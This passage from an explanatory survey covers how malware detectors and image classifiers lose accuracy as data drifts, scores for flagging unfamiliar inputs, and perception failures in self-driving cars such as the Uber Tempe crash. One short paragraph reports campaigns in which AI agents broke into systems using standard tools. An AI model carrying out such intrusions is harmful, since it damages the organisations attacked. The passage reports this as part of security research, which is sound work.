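2. Within each test period, the malicious and benign files must come from the same stretch of time. (The training files should meet this condition too.)
3. The share of malware in the test must be close to the share that the detector will meet in use.

Malware and benign apps need to come from the same period because a detector can otherwise score well by telling old apps from new ones. For example, if the malware comes from an old archive and the benign apps come from this year's app store, the detector can check whether an app uses recent Android functions, which is weak evidence of whether it is malicious. Estimates of the share of malware among Android apps ranged from about 6% to 19%, and *TESSERACT* uses 10%. Only the test data has to match this share, so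 developers can train on whatever mix works best.

The team measured the effect of breaking each rule, using 129,728 Android apps and two detectors. Drebin (also the name of a dataset from the same makers) adds up weights for features such as permissions and web addresses. MaMaDroid records how an app's functions call one another.

| Test set-up | Drebin F1 | MaMaDroid F1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random cross-validation | 0.91 | 0.83 |
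| Malware and benign apps from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| 90% malware in training and test | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| All three rules kept | 0.58 | 0.32 |

MaMaDroid looked nearly perfect when the data contained too much malware, but it was close to useless under realistic conditions. Mismatched periods can also lower a score, as they did for Drebin's F1 when the team repeated the comparison on a larger dataset. A score from mismatched periods is therefore hard to interpret, even as an upper limit.

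### Area under time

A detector tested over many months produces many scores. To summarise them, *TESSERACT* introduced area under time (AUT), which is the area under a plot of the scores, scaled so that a perfect detector gets 1. If P(k) is the score in month k and the test lasts N months, then:

AUT = 1 / (N − 1) × the sum, for k from 1 to N − 1, of [P(k) + P(k + 1)] / 2

Suppose a detector's F1 is 0.80 in the first month, 0.60 in the second and 0.50 in the third. The average of the first two scores is 0.70 and the average of the last two is 0.55. With N = 3, AUT is (0.70 + 0.55) / 2, or 0.625. This is close to the ordinary mean of the three scores, 0.633, but differs slightly because AUT gives the first and last months half as much weight as the months between them.

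P can be any measure, such as precision or detection rate, and the periods can be weeks or years. An AUT over 12 months is not comparable with one over 48 months, because a longer test usually includes more decay. AUT also doesn't show whether performance rose or fell. A detector that improved from 0.50 to 0.60 to 0.80 would get the same 0.625 as the failing one, so a monitoring team still needs the monthly scores.

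### Four years of Android apps

The extended version of *TESSERACT* applies the rules to 259,230 Android apps, about 10% of them malicious. The team trained Drebin and DeepDrebin on apps from 2014, then tested both on apps from 2015 to 2018 without retraining. DeepDrebin is a neural network that uses the same features as Drebin.

| Test | Drebin | DeepDrebin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random cross-validation (F1) | 0.85 | 0.84 |
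| 2015 (AUT of F1) | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| 2016 (AUT of F1) | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| 2017 (AUT of F1) | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| 2018 (AUT of F1) | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| All four years (AUT of F1) | 0.50 | 0.49 |

Cross-validation gave an F1 of about 0.85, but the detectors averaged about 0.50 over the next four years. Most of the loss came in the first three years. Scores also fluctuated within years. Drebin averaged 0.31 in the first quarter of 2017, 0.55 in the third quarter of 2018 and 0.14 in the fourth. Extending a smooth curve would not have predicted the last drop, which is a good reason to monitor a detector rather than replace it on a fixed schedule.

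Deep learning did not stop detectors from losing accuracy. In the earlier two-year experiment, the neural network had seemed to lose accuracy more slowly than the other detectors. In the longer test, it outperformed Drebin in 2016, but the two performed equally well overall.

Most of the errors were misses. Over the four years, Drebin's detection rate averaged 39% and its precision 75%. Its false positives also increased, from 596 benign apps in the first two years to 2,605 in the next two. The later period may have contained more apps, but precision also fell after the second year, so changes in benign software probably reduced accuracy somewhat. This is slightly at odds with the experiment by Chow and colleagues, in which benign apps had a small effect.

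Both studies also draw on AndroZoo, a large public archive of Android apps, and cover the same years. Drebin's bad quarter at the start of 2017 coincides with Dnotua's arrival. The four-year AUT of 0.50 may therefore depend heavily on a few families, and a detector facing different new families could have lost accuracy faster or more slowly.

### Twelve years of Android apps

LAMDA is a much longer test. Haque and colleagues took 1,008,381 apps from AndroZoo, covering 2013 to 2025 except for 2015, when the archive lacked usable entries. They trained four kinds of detector on 2013 and 2014, holding back the last month of each year as a test without much drift. The best on that test was LightGBM, which builds a large number of small decision trees and adds up their outputs:

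| Test period | F1 (mean ± standard deviation) | Malware missed | False positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Held-back months of 2013 and 2014 | 97.5 ± 0.2 | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| 2016–2017 | 59.5 ± 28.2 | 50.5% | 1.9% |
| 2018–2025 | 47.2 ± 27.3 | 64.1% | 1.3% |

The standard deviations are very large, and they cover both repeated training runs and different years. The middle period contains only two years, and Haque and colleagues report a sharp drop between them. If most of the spread comes from that drop, F1 was in the high 80s in 2016 and the low 30s in 2017, so the average of 59.5 is not close to either year. F1 then recovered somewhat from 2019 to 2022 and fell sharply again between 2023 and 2024. F1 can partly recover without retraining if a later year's malware happens to resemble the training data more than earlier malware did.

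Haque and colleagues aimed for equal numbers of malicious and benign apps, which breaks *TESSERACT*'s rule about a realistic share of malware. They argue that balance exposes a detector to more malware families and more varied behaviour. They could not find enough malware from some years, so malicious apps make up about 37% of the collection.

This choice has a limited effect on the main finding. Applying LightGBM's average detection and false positive rates to a stream with 10% malware gives F1 scores of roughly 88, 60 and 49 for the three periods. This adjustment lowers the first score by about ten points and barely changes the later ones, so the decay remains large. Year-to-year changes in the mix are a bigger problem. Malware was scarce in 2017, 2023, 2024 and 2025, which by itself lowers precision and F1. This scarcity may explain some of the sharp drops, but it cannot explain the rise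 in the share of malware missed.

The false positive rate fell as the detector aged. Haque and colleagues suggest that benign apps behaved more consistently over time. Alternatively, the clues LightGBM had learned may have become rarer in all apps, so that it flagged fewer malicious and benign ones. Lowering the threshold would then recover only some of the lost detections, because the detector also became worse at ranking malicious apps above benign ones, which changing the threshold cannot fix. The chance that a random malicious app outscored a random benign one fell from 99.6% in the held-back months to 78% in 2018–2025.

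The same method held up better over time on APIGraph, an older Android dataset. LightGBM trained on data from 2012 had an F1 of 86 on 2013, 67 on 2014 and an average of 68 for 2015 to 2018. The two Android datasets therefore give quite different estimates of how fast the same kind of detector loses performance.

### Twelve weeks of recent files

EMBER2024 reports a more encouraging result. Its detector caught 94.48% of malicious files, at a 1% false positive rate, when tested on files up to 12 weeks newer than its training data. Joyce and colleagues concluded that the detector's features resist drift over a few weeks. The detection rate is for all 12 weeks combined, so it would not show a decline towards the end. They removed near-duplicate files only within each week, so some test files may still closely resemble training files from other weeks.

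Joyce and colleagues also tested the detector on two harder groups: 2,709 files from the 75 unseen families, and the 6,315 malicious files that every antivirus product had missed at first. They combined each group with the benign files from the main test and measured the area under the precision-recall curve. This curve plots precision against detection rate as the threshold moves from strict to lenient, and a perfect detector has an area of 1.

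| Malicious files in the test | Share of malware in the test | Precision-recall area |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main test set (303,000) | 50% | 0.997 |
| 75 unseen families (2,709) | 0.9% | 0.899 |
| Files that every product first missed (6,315) | 2.0% | 0.572 |

These areas are not directly comparable, because precision depends on how common malware is. If the unseen families were as easy to catch as other malware, then at the 1% false positive rate the detector would flag about 2,560 of the 2,709 malicious files and 3,030 of the 303,000 benign ones. Its precision would be 46%, compared with 99% on the main test set, even though it would be working just as well. Some of the drop from 0.997 to 0.899 therefore comes from the class mix. Joyce and colleagues conclude that the detector is clearly worse on new families. They are probably right, given how badly an older detector did on Dnotua, but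 the two areas alone are not enough to measure how much worse it is.

The evidence that the detector does worse is firmer for the files that every product first missed. They make up a larger share of their test than the unseen families do of theirs, which should raise the area under the curve, yet it is much lower. The chance that a random benign file outscores a random malicious one, which does not depend on the class mix, was well below 1% on the main test set and 4.6% with these files. Age does not explain the difference, because Joyce and colleagues gathered the missed files from all 64 weeks, including the year that supplied the training data. They differ from the other files in having already got past about 70 products, and a detector can struggle with such files on its first day in use.

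### Why the Android and Windows results differ

EMBER2024 consists mostly of Windows programs, but the studies differ in so many other ways that it is hard to tell whether these results mean Windows detectors age more slowly.

The length of the test probably matters most. Drebin averaged an F1 of 0.75 in its first three months, but 0.50 over four years. Nobody has tested the EMBER2024 detector on files from several years later, and it might do much worse on them.

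Class mix accounts for a little more of the gap. If malware made up 10% of the test set instead of half, the EMBER2024 detector would have an F1 of about 0.93. That is still well above 0.75, so time and class mix do not explain the whole gap.

The training data and features differ too. Joyce and colleagues trained on 2.6 million files, whereas Drebin was trained on fewer than 60,000 apps. Drebin checks for particular permissions, function calls and web addresses, which can fall out of use. The EMBER2024 features include many general measurements, such as how often each byte value occurs in a file. These may change more slowly, but nobody has tested this by training detectors with each feature set on the same files.

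Results on the Android apps in EMBER2024 are the best evidence against blaming the platform alone. A detector that Joyce and colleagues trained only on Android files ranked a random malicious app above a random benign one 98.7% of the time over the same 12 weeks. The figure for Windows programs was about 99.9%. Even this small gap may not be due to the platform, because the Android detector had far fewer training files and could use only the general features.

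In a longer test on Windows, the extended *TESSERACT* study trained a detector on three months of the older EMBER files from 2017 and got an AUT of 0.80 over the next 21 months. Drebin's AUT on Android was 0.61 over 24 months. *TESSERACT* attributes the difference to the slower development of Windows, which seems plausible. But over a third of the Windows files were malicious, and a file counted as malware only if at least 40 antivirus products flagged it, which favours easy cases. The dataset's makers also deliberately put more evasive malware into the 2018 files, which caused part of the decay. A test on PDF files gave an AUT of 0.97, but it lasted only ten weeks.

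None of these detectors was retrained after release, so the figures show what happens without retraining. Companies do retrain their detectors, and researchers at Berkeley have studied monthly updates for Android detectors. The figures are therefore less useful for predicting how a regularly updated detector will perform.

### Ageing detectors and deliberate manipulation

The errors described so far involve malware in the form in which it was released. An attacker can also alter a program specifically to fool a detector, and this may be easier when the detector is old. *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (2026) describes an experiment on Android apps from 2008 to 2020. The researchers trained detectors on apps from a single year, made small changes to the recorded features of apps from other years, and counted how many altered apps the detectors still classified correctly.

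Accuracy on the altered apps fell as the gap in years grew. The rank correlation between the gap and the loss of accuracy was between 0.56 and 0.76, depending on the features and on whether the apps had run on real or simulated phones. A value of 1 would mean that every increase in the gap came with a larger loss. Retraining on all earlier years reduced the loss for detectors that used an app's declared permissions, but not for those that used records of the app's behaviour while running.

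Part of this result reflects ordinary ageing, because an app that the detector already gets wrong counts as a failure whether or not anyone alters it. The researchers also measured the share of correct verdicts that their changes overturned, which better separates the effect of manipulation from that of ageing. That share rose with the gap only in some set-ups. They also changed lists of features rather than real apps, so some of the altered versions might not work as programs. The evidence that detectors become easier to manipulate as they age is therefore only suggestive. Still, a team that tests its detector against deliberate evasion at release should probably repeat the test later, because the original result may no longer hold.

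### Malware written with AI

Language models can write working code, so they could speed up every kind of change described above. The direct evidence so far comes mainly from security companies, which see real attacks but also sell protection against them.

*The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (McBroom, 2026) analyses 405 malware samples that involve AI in some way. It was written for Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Some samples contained code written by a language model, some used a model while running, and some merely posed as a well-known AI product. Only 12 had appeared on customers' computers that ran the company's monitoring software. The rest existed only in sandboxes and on VirusTotal, and many of these were demonstrations or researchers' experiments. McBroom reports that the company's products blocked every attempt to deliver a sample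 to a customer, and argues that AI changes how people write malware but not how it behaves when it runs.

The count is useful evidence against the impression that AI-written malware is already everywhere. It is weaker evidence that such malware is rare, because an analyst can include a sample only after noticing signs of AI in it, and competent code from a language model may show none. The claim about blocking relies on a detector's record of its own successes, which leaves out the malware it missed.

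In an earlier report from February 2026, Unit 42 wrote that attackers had moved to "routine operational use" of AI during 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Low-Skilled Cybercriminals Use AI to Perform "Vibe Extortion" Attacks*. This is compatible with Unit 42's later statement because much of the routine use was researching targets, writing messages and automating parts of an extortion campaign, none of which leaves a malware sample to count.

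IBM X-Force's *A Slopoly start to AI-enhanced ransomware attacks* describes a new backdoor, a program that gives an intruder continuing access. The company's researchers found it in early 2026 on a server that a ransomware gang had broken into. They named it Slopoly and judged that a language model had probably written it, because the code had unusually thorough comments and clear variable names. The comments called the program "polymorphic", meaning able to change its own code, but it could not do this. The researchers rated it "mediocre at best" technically, but it helped the gang keep access for more than a week. They think language models mainly help criminals by reducing the time it takes to develop new tools.

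That speed matters for drift even if the code is mediocre. Dnotua did not need to be sophisticated to evade a detector that had not been trained on it. If language models let criminals write a new backdoor for each campaign, detectors will face more new families, with fewer training samples of each. Nobody has yet shown that this is happening on a large scale, and counting AI-linked samples would not show it. Tracking how many new families appear each month and how long each one lasts would be a better test.

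AI can also help attackers who use no new malware. *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026) reports campaigns in which AI agents broke into systems with standard tools. A detector that judges files may find nothing unusual in such an attack, because the harm comes from how the agents use the tools.

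## Scores that flag inputs unlike the training data

A detector can quickly learn to catch a new malware family such as Dnotua, but only after somebody notices it. One way to notice new families is to score how much each incoming input differs from the training data and flag the inputs with extreme scores. This needs no labels for the new data. Researchers have developed most of these scores on photographs, because it is easy to find pictures of objects that a classifier wasn't trained on, but cars and malware scanners need the same kind of warning.

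### Why a classifier names objects it has never seen

An image classifier computes one number for each class, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities with the softmax function:

probability of class k = e^(logit of k) / the sum, over all classes, of e^(logit)

A classifier's probabilities always add up to 1. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of showing a picture of an aeroplane to a classifier trained only on cats and dogs. The classifier has to divide all of the probability between "cat" and "dog".

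The classifier may divide the probability unevenly between "cat" and "dog" even when the image shows neither. Training rewards it for finding features that separate cats from dogs. If pointed shapes count heavily towards "cat", an aeroplane's tail fin may count towards "cat" too. The exponential in the formula then turns a gap of 3 between the two logits into odds of about 20 to 1, and a gap of 6 into odds of about 400 to 1.

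Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved more generally that the top probability from a network built from ReLUs almost always approaches 100% as an input moves ever further in one direction. A ReLU is a common component that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A network of ReLUs divides the space of possible inputs into regions, and within each region the logits change linearly with the input. The moving input eventually stays in one region, where the gap between the top two logits almost always keeps growing. Real photographs can't move away forever because pixel brightness has a maximum, so the theorem doesn't determine how confident a network will be about any particular strange photograph.

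### The top probability as a score

*Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015) reported that rejecting images whose highest class probability (the maximum softmax probability) was low helped somewhat with unknown objects, but did not solve the problem of images that fool a network. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) made this probability the standard baseline for comparing other scores.

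Hendrycks and Gimpel accepted that a classifier's top probability is misleading as a measure of confidence. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its top probability averaged 91%. But real digits usually scored higher, so a threshold could separate many of the noise images from the digits. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits them with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and says their baseline, which applies a threshold to the top probability, was still not easy to surpass.

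Hendrycks and Gimpel measured success with AUROC, the area under a curve that plots the share of ordinary inputs correctly accepted against the share of novel inputs mistakenly accepted as the threshold moves. AUROC equals the chance that a random ordinary input gets a higher familiarity score than a random novel one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. They got 90% when separating digits from noise.

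The other usual measure is the false positive rate at 95% detection, or FPR95. Most papers treat ordinary inputs as the thing to detect, so they set the threshold to accept 95% of ordinary inputs and report the share of novel inputs that it also accepts. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark covering about 40 methods, instead treats novel inputs as the thing to detect. It sets the threshold to catch 95% of novel inputs and reports the share of ordinary inputs wrongly flagged. Lower is better under both conventions, but figures from one are not comparable with figures from the other. The FPR95 figures below all follow the more common convention.

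### Energy

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed replacing the top probability with a quantity they call energy. In its simplest form:

energy = −log(the sum, over all classes, of e^(logit))

A lower energy is supposed to mean a more familiar input. Take two inputs to a three-class classifier:

| Logits | Top probability | Energy |
| --- | --- | --- |
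| 5, 2, 1 | 0.94 | −5.1 |
| 10, 7, 6 | 0.94 | −10.1 |

The second set of logits is the first with 5 added to each. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so the top probability is the same, but the energy differs because it also depends on the logits' overall size. Energy can therefore distinguish inputs that the top probability cannot. The example does not show that the first input is novel, because it does not explain why novel inputs should have small logits.

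Liu and colleagues argue that training lowers the energy of familiar inputs, but standard training does not guarantee this. It rewards only the right probabilities, and adding a constant to every logit changes the energy but not the probabilities. Whether energy tracks familiarity therefore needs to be tested on each network. In their example, a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as cats and trucks, gave a familiar photograph a top probability of 1.0 and a photograph of a house number 0.99. The familiar photograph had the lower energy, at −11.2 compared with −7.1.

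Across six collections of novel images, the energy score cut the average FPR95 from 51% to 33%. The average AUROC rose only from 90.9% to 91.9%, and AUROC fell on two of the collections. The energy score therefore helped considerably at the threshold used for FPR95, but it didn't rank the images much better overall.

### Distance from the training data

Other scores use the features that a network computes just before the logits. The Mahalanobis score, which Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) introduced in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, measures how far an input's features f lie from the average features μ of each class:

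squared distance to a class = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

The score uses the nearest class. Σ is a table of how much the features vary within the classes, individually and together, and dividing by it gives less weight to deviations where large ones are common. Suppose one feature typically varies by 10 and another, unrelated feature by 1. A deviation of 10 from the average on the first adds 1 to the squared distance, while a deviation of 5 on the second adds 25.

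Lee and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 network on photographs of house numbers, with each score's threshold set to accept 95% of CIFAR-10 images. The top probability flagged 32% of the house numbers, and the plain Mahalanobis score flagged 55%. The Mahalanobis score flagged 96% when they also made a small calculated change to each image and combined distances from several layers of the network.

The Mahalanobis score assumes that the feature vectors of each class follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) tested this assumption, found that it failed, and proposed a score that does not need it. They scale every feature vector to length 1, store the vectors of the training images, and measure the distance from a new image to its k-th nearest stored neighbour (the 50th, for CIFAR-10). Using the k-th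 neighbour keeps one odd training image from making a strange input look familiar.

On CIFAR-10, the nearest-neighbour score had an average FPR95 of 29%, against 38% for Mahalanobis, but which score did better depended on the test images. Mahalanobis was much better on house numbers (9% against 28%) and much worse on photographs of places (84% against 48%). The nearest-neighbour score requires storing training features, which Zhang and colleagues warn could expose private training data to attack.

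Scaling the feature vectors also helped the older Mahalanobis score. Without scaling, novel images with short feature vectors can get scores typical of familiar images. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) scales the vectors to length 1 before computing the score, and reports that this version beat nearest neighbours in every case tested.

### Training with example outliers

The scores so far work on a finished network. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, instead changed the training, by adding a large set of irrelevant images or texts. The network minimises:

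usual loss on the training data + α × loss on the outliers, where the right answer for an outlier is an equal probability for every class

With ten classes, the network learns to assign each class a probability of 10% when given an outlier, and α sets how much weight this gets relative to ordinary accuracy. The training is meant to produce uncertain predictions on new inputs too, even those that resemble none of the outliers. Hendrycks and colleagues found that the benefit extended to unseen kinds of anomaly.

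In the CIFAR-10 tests by Liu and colleagues, outlier exposure reduced the top probability's average FPR95 from 51% to 9%. Using the same outliers to adjust the energies during training gave an average FPR95 of 3%. These are the best results in their comparison, but they depend on having suitable outliers. On CIFAR-100, a similar set with a hundred classes, Zhang and colleagues found that outlier exposure raised the top probability's AUROC from 80% to 88% on novel images resembling the ordinary ones. One of the two collections of novel images also resembled the training outliers. On digits, textures and scenes, outlier exposure reached an AUROC of 81%, and several scores that use no outliers did better.

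### What rare novelty costs

A threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary inputs flags the other 5%. If one input in 10,000 is novel, then 10,000 inputs produce about 500 needless flags, even if the score catches every novel input. With an FPR95 of 33%, as for energy above, the score misses 33% of novel inputs, so there are about 750 needless flags for each one caught. A company that can label 80 files a day by hand would need over six days to check 500 flags.

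AUROC gives no warning of this, because it ignores how rare novel inputs are.

A stricter threshold produces fewer flags but can miss most novel inputs. Suppose the scores of ordinary and novel inputs follow two bell curves of equal width, and the AUROC is 95%. A threshold that flags 5% of ordinary inputs then catches 75% of novel ones. A threshold that flags only one ordinary input in 10,000, instead of 500, catches just 8% of novel ones. Real scores do not follow exact bell curves, so a team needs to measure this trade-off on its own data, at a threshold that produces no more flags than it has time to check.

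### Near and far novelty

Novel inputs differ in how novel they are. To a classifier of dog breeds, an unlisted breed is near novelty and a page of handwriting is far novelty. OpenOOD tests the two separately. These are some of its AUROC figures, in per cent, for scores applied to finished networks, with ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes) and CIFAR-10 as the familiar data:

| Score | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far |
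| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top probability | 76.0 | 85.2 | 88.0 | 90.7 |
| Energy | 75.9 | 89.5 | 87.6 | 91.2 |
| Mahalanobis (2018 form) | 55.4 | 74.3 | 84.2 | 89.7 |
| Nearest neighbour | 71.1 | 90.2 | 90.6 | 93.0 |
| ASH | 78.2 | 95.7 | 75.3 | 78.5 |

ASH removes weak feature values and rescales the rest before computing an energy score. It led on ImageNet but came last of these five methods on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, the nearest-neighbour score beat the top-probability score by five points on inputs very unlike the training data, but trailed it by five points on inputs that were more similar. Zhang and colleagues concluded that no method is best in every case.

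Near novelty was harder to detect than far novelty for every score in the table. For ImageNet this is partly true by definition, because Zhang and colleagues sorted the novel collections into near and far by how well the scores detected them. The CIFAR-10 grouping is better evidence because it is based on what the images show. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) extends the comparison to single objects within a scene, using near, far and "farther" groups.

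How a network was trained also affects which score works best. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) applied 21 scores to 56 ImageNet networks with the same design but different training methods. The kind of novelty explained 34% of the variation in AUROC, and the pairing of score with training method explained another 21%, more than the score or the training method did alone. SCALE, a score related to ASH, had the best average rank. But SCALE, ASH and some others did best or nearly best on the network with the standard training, probably because they were developed on networks like it. Scores based on distances or feature statistics generally varied less from network to network.

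More accurate classifiers did not reliably make better monitors either. AUROC rose with accuracy until accuracy reached the standard network's 76%, then declined slightly. A team that raises accuracy by changing its training method should therefore recheck its novelty score.

A benchmark from September 2026 shows how hard it can be to detect novel inputs that resemble the training classes. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) searched ImageNet's 50,000 validation images for mistakes and found 655 that show something outside the 1,000 classes, such as a fish called a Denison barb that ImageNet had labelled an electric ray. Over half show close relatives of the class they were mistaken for. These novel images come from the same collection as the ordinary ones, whereas other benchmarks take them from elsewhere, which may let a score react to a different style of photograph.

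Rozumnyi and colleagues tested 21 scores on eight conventional classifiers. With the most accurate classifier, and the best score for each collection, FPR95 was 1% for photographs of plants, 17% for a widely used near-novelty set called NINCO, and 65% for the new images. No conventional classifier got below 64% on the new images. The scaled Mahalanobis score or a close variant did best for six of the eight classifiers, although the method had done badly in OpenOOD and its reported leads over the runner-up were only two or three points. An ordinary stream would probably not be as hard as the new images, because people had already mistaken every one of them for a listed class, so the 65% is close to a worst case.

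### Whether vision-language models help

A vision-language model learns from images paired with text and represents both as vectors in the same space. Without further training, it can classify a photograph by finding the class name with the most similar vector. Zhang and colleagues found in 2023 that CLIP, an early model of this kind, was substantially better than a conventional classifier at detecting far novelty but had mixed results on near novelty.

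On the 655 images, eight such models did no better than conventional classifiers when they used only the 1,000 class names. Their best FPR95 figures ranged from 72% to 87%. They improved when Rozumnyi and colleagues added negative labels, which are names of things outside the list:

score = similarity to listed names / (similarity to listed names + similarity to negative labels)

Here each similarity is a sum of exponentials over the names, much as in softmax. If a picture of a barb has a total of 3 for the listed names and 9 for the negative labels, its score is 0.25, and a low score means novel. The choice of negative labels made a large difference:

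| Negative labels | Average FPR95 over eight models | Best model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 78% | 72% |
| Dictionary words unlike any listed class | 75% | 69% |
| About 20 close relatives of each class, from a language model | 59% | 51% |
| The true names of the novel objects | 14% | 6% |

The last row is not a usable monitor, since nobody knows the names of novel objects in advance. But it shows that the models' features can separate most of these images, and that much of the remaining difficulty is guessing the right names. (The 59% may be slightly flattering. A language model's descriptions also helped the annotators decide which images to keep, which could favour objects that language models readily name.)

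Large pretrained models have made it easier to detect inputs that are very different from a detector's training data. They also offer a new way to detect unfamiliar inputs that closely resemble that data, though this problem remains unsolved. Their advantage comes partly from their pretraining data, which probably included many of the "novel" objects. For example, the Denison barb, a freshwater fish, is not an ImageNet class, but pictures of it are on the web.

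### Unfamiliar features and actual errors

Li and colleagues object that all of these scores measure something other than novelty. A distance score measures whether an input's features are unusual, and a probability score measures whether the classifier is uncertain which listed class to choose. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. Its training had not required features that separate dogs from cats, and the Mahalanobis score distinguished the dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of 54%, barely better than guessing. Familiar images can also be mistaken for novel ones. When an ordinary ImageNet photograph contains several listed objects, the classifier is rightly uncertain, and probability scores barely distinguish such photographs from novel images (an AUROC of about 60%).

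They also tested the usual remedies. Combining distance and probability scores did not help consistently. Adding an "other" class worked only for inputs similar to the examples in that class. One network was trained to recognise keyboards, porcupines and "other", with cups and skyscrapers among the "other" pictures. It recognised bottles and cans as "other", but not hamsters and mice. Measuring uncertainty about the network's parameters becomes less useful as training data grows, because that uncertainty shrinks even though novel objects remain just as novel. Models that estimate how likely each input is can also fail, and in one test a better fit to the familiar data made novel inputs harder to detect.

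Detection improves only slowly as networks get larger and learn more features. To estimate the best that any distance score could do, Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the features of both familiar and novel images. Even with their largest network, the classifier's AUROC was more than 5 points below perfect on a set of novel images that resembled the familiar ones. They call this shortfall irreducible, which is a little strong, because their classifier could draw only straight boundaries and a curved one might separate more of the images.

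One reply is that a monitor can be useful without being perfect, and scores above 95% on inputs far from the training data support this. The results with negative labels are a better reply to the argument about dogs and cats, because a model trained on broader data does have features for things outside its list of classes. These results do not refute Li and colleagues, who were mainly criticising classifiers trained only on their own classes.

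How much the objection matters also depends on what the flags are for. Krumpl and colleagues measured, for three scores, how well each one separates different groups of images. Here are the average AUROC figures:

| Score | Ordinary images: right from wrong answers | Novel images from rightly classified ones | Novel images from wrongly classified ones |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top probability | 84.8% | 90.7% | 67.7% |
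| Nearest neighbour | 63.2% | 89.1% | 84.0% |
| GRAM | 50.0% | 89.7% | 89.7% |

GRAM compares feature statistics from several layers with those of the training data. It responds to novelty but is useless for finding errors on ordinary images. The top probability responds to both novelty and such errors. That is a fault if the aim is to collect samples of a new class, but it may be an advantage if the aim is to send doubtful cases to a person, who would also want to see the classifier's ordinary mistakes.

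The same distinction affects how to count flags on familiar objects in unfamiliar conditions, such as a blurred photograph of a dog or a drawing of one. When Zhang and colleagues added such images to the ImageNet data, the top probability's AUROC on near novelty fell from 76% to 61%. Their benchmark counts a flag on a blurred dog as a mistake because dog is one of the classifier's known classes. But the classifier's own accuracy fell from 76% to 54% on the enlarged set, so some of those flags would have been on images it misclassified. Li and colleagues found that outlier exposure reduced a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on altered images of familiar objects by more than 10%, so a team that adopts it to catch new classes may get more errors on the old ones.

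## Unusual vehicles and other unfamiliar scenes on the road

The scores in the previous section apply to one picture at a time. A self-driving car has to identify each object, predict where it is going and decide how to respond. In the best-documented failures, the car had usually detected the object, and the error came later.

### From detection to braking

In March 2018, a test car run by Uber killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published an unusually full account of how the car's software worked. It had five stages:

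1. Detection: cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) register that an object is there.
2. Classification: the software labels the object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other".
3. Tracking: it links successive sightings of the object to work out its heading and speed.
4. Motion prediction: it projects possible paths from the object's past positions and from the usual goal of its class. A vehicle in a lane, for example, normally gets the goal of continuing along that lane.
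5. Planning: it changes the car's speed or steering if a predicted path crosses the car's own.

Errors in one stage can spread to the next. In Uber's software, whenever an object's class changed, the prediction stage ignored the object's previous positions. The software assigned no goal to objects labelled "other", so it treated them as stationary.

### The crash in Tempe

The pedestrian was pushing a bicycle across the road at night, away from any crosswalk. Radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 44 mph.

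| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted movement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Along the next lane and standing still, alternating |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
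| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The software detected the woman but never labelled her a pedestrian, and the NTSB found that its design made no allowance for people crossing away from crosswalks. Each time the software changed her label, it discarded the evidence that she was moving steadily across the road, so it predicted her path incorrectly.

Planning failed too. When the software registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, it held off braking for a second, a delay that Uber had added to prevent hard braking for false alarms. It was also designed not to brake hard if that could no longer prevent the collision. Under the software's braking limits, the car needed about 42 metres to stop, a distance it covered in just over two seconds, so a correct prediction 2.6 seconds before impact would have been barely early enough. The safety driver, who was supposed to take over in an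 emergency, was looking down until about a second before impact.

Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its class changes.

### Familiar vehicles, wrong predictions

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, described two collisions in Phoenix on December 11, 2023 in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. A tow truck in the centre turn lane was pulling a pickup truck backwards and at an angle, so that the pickup stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo car came up behind, wrongly predicted how the pickup would move, and hit it. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later another Waymo car hit the same pickup, but nobody was hurt in either collision.

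Waymo (2024) attributed the error to a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two vehicles. Pickups are familiar, but this one was in an unusual pose, and the failure was in motion prediction. The repeat collision shows a risk specific to fleets. Cars running the same software are likely to make the same mistake in the same scene, so how quickly the company responds to the first error matters a great deal.

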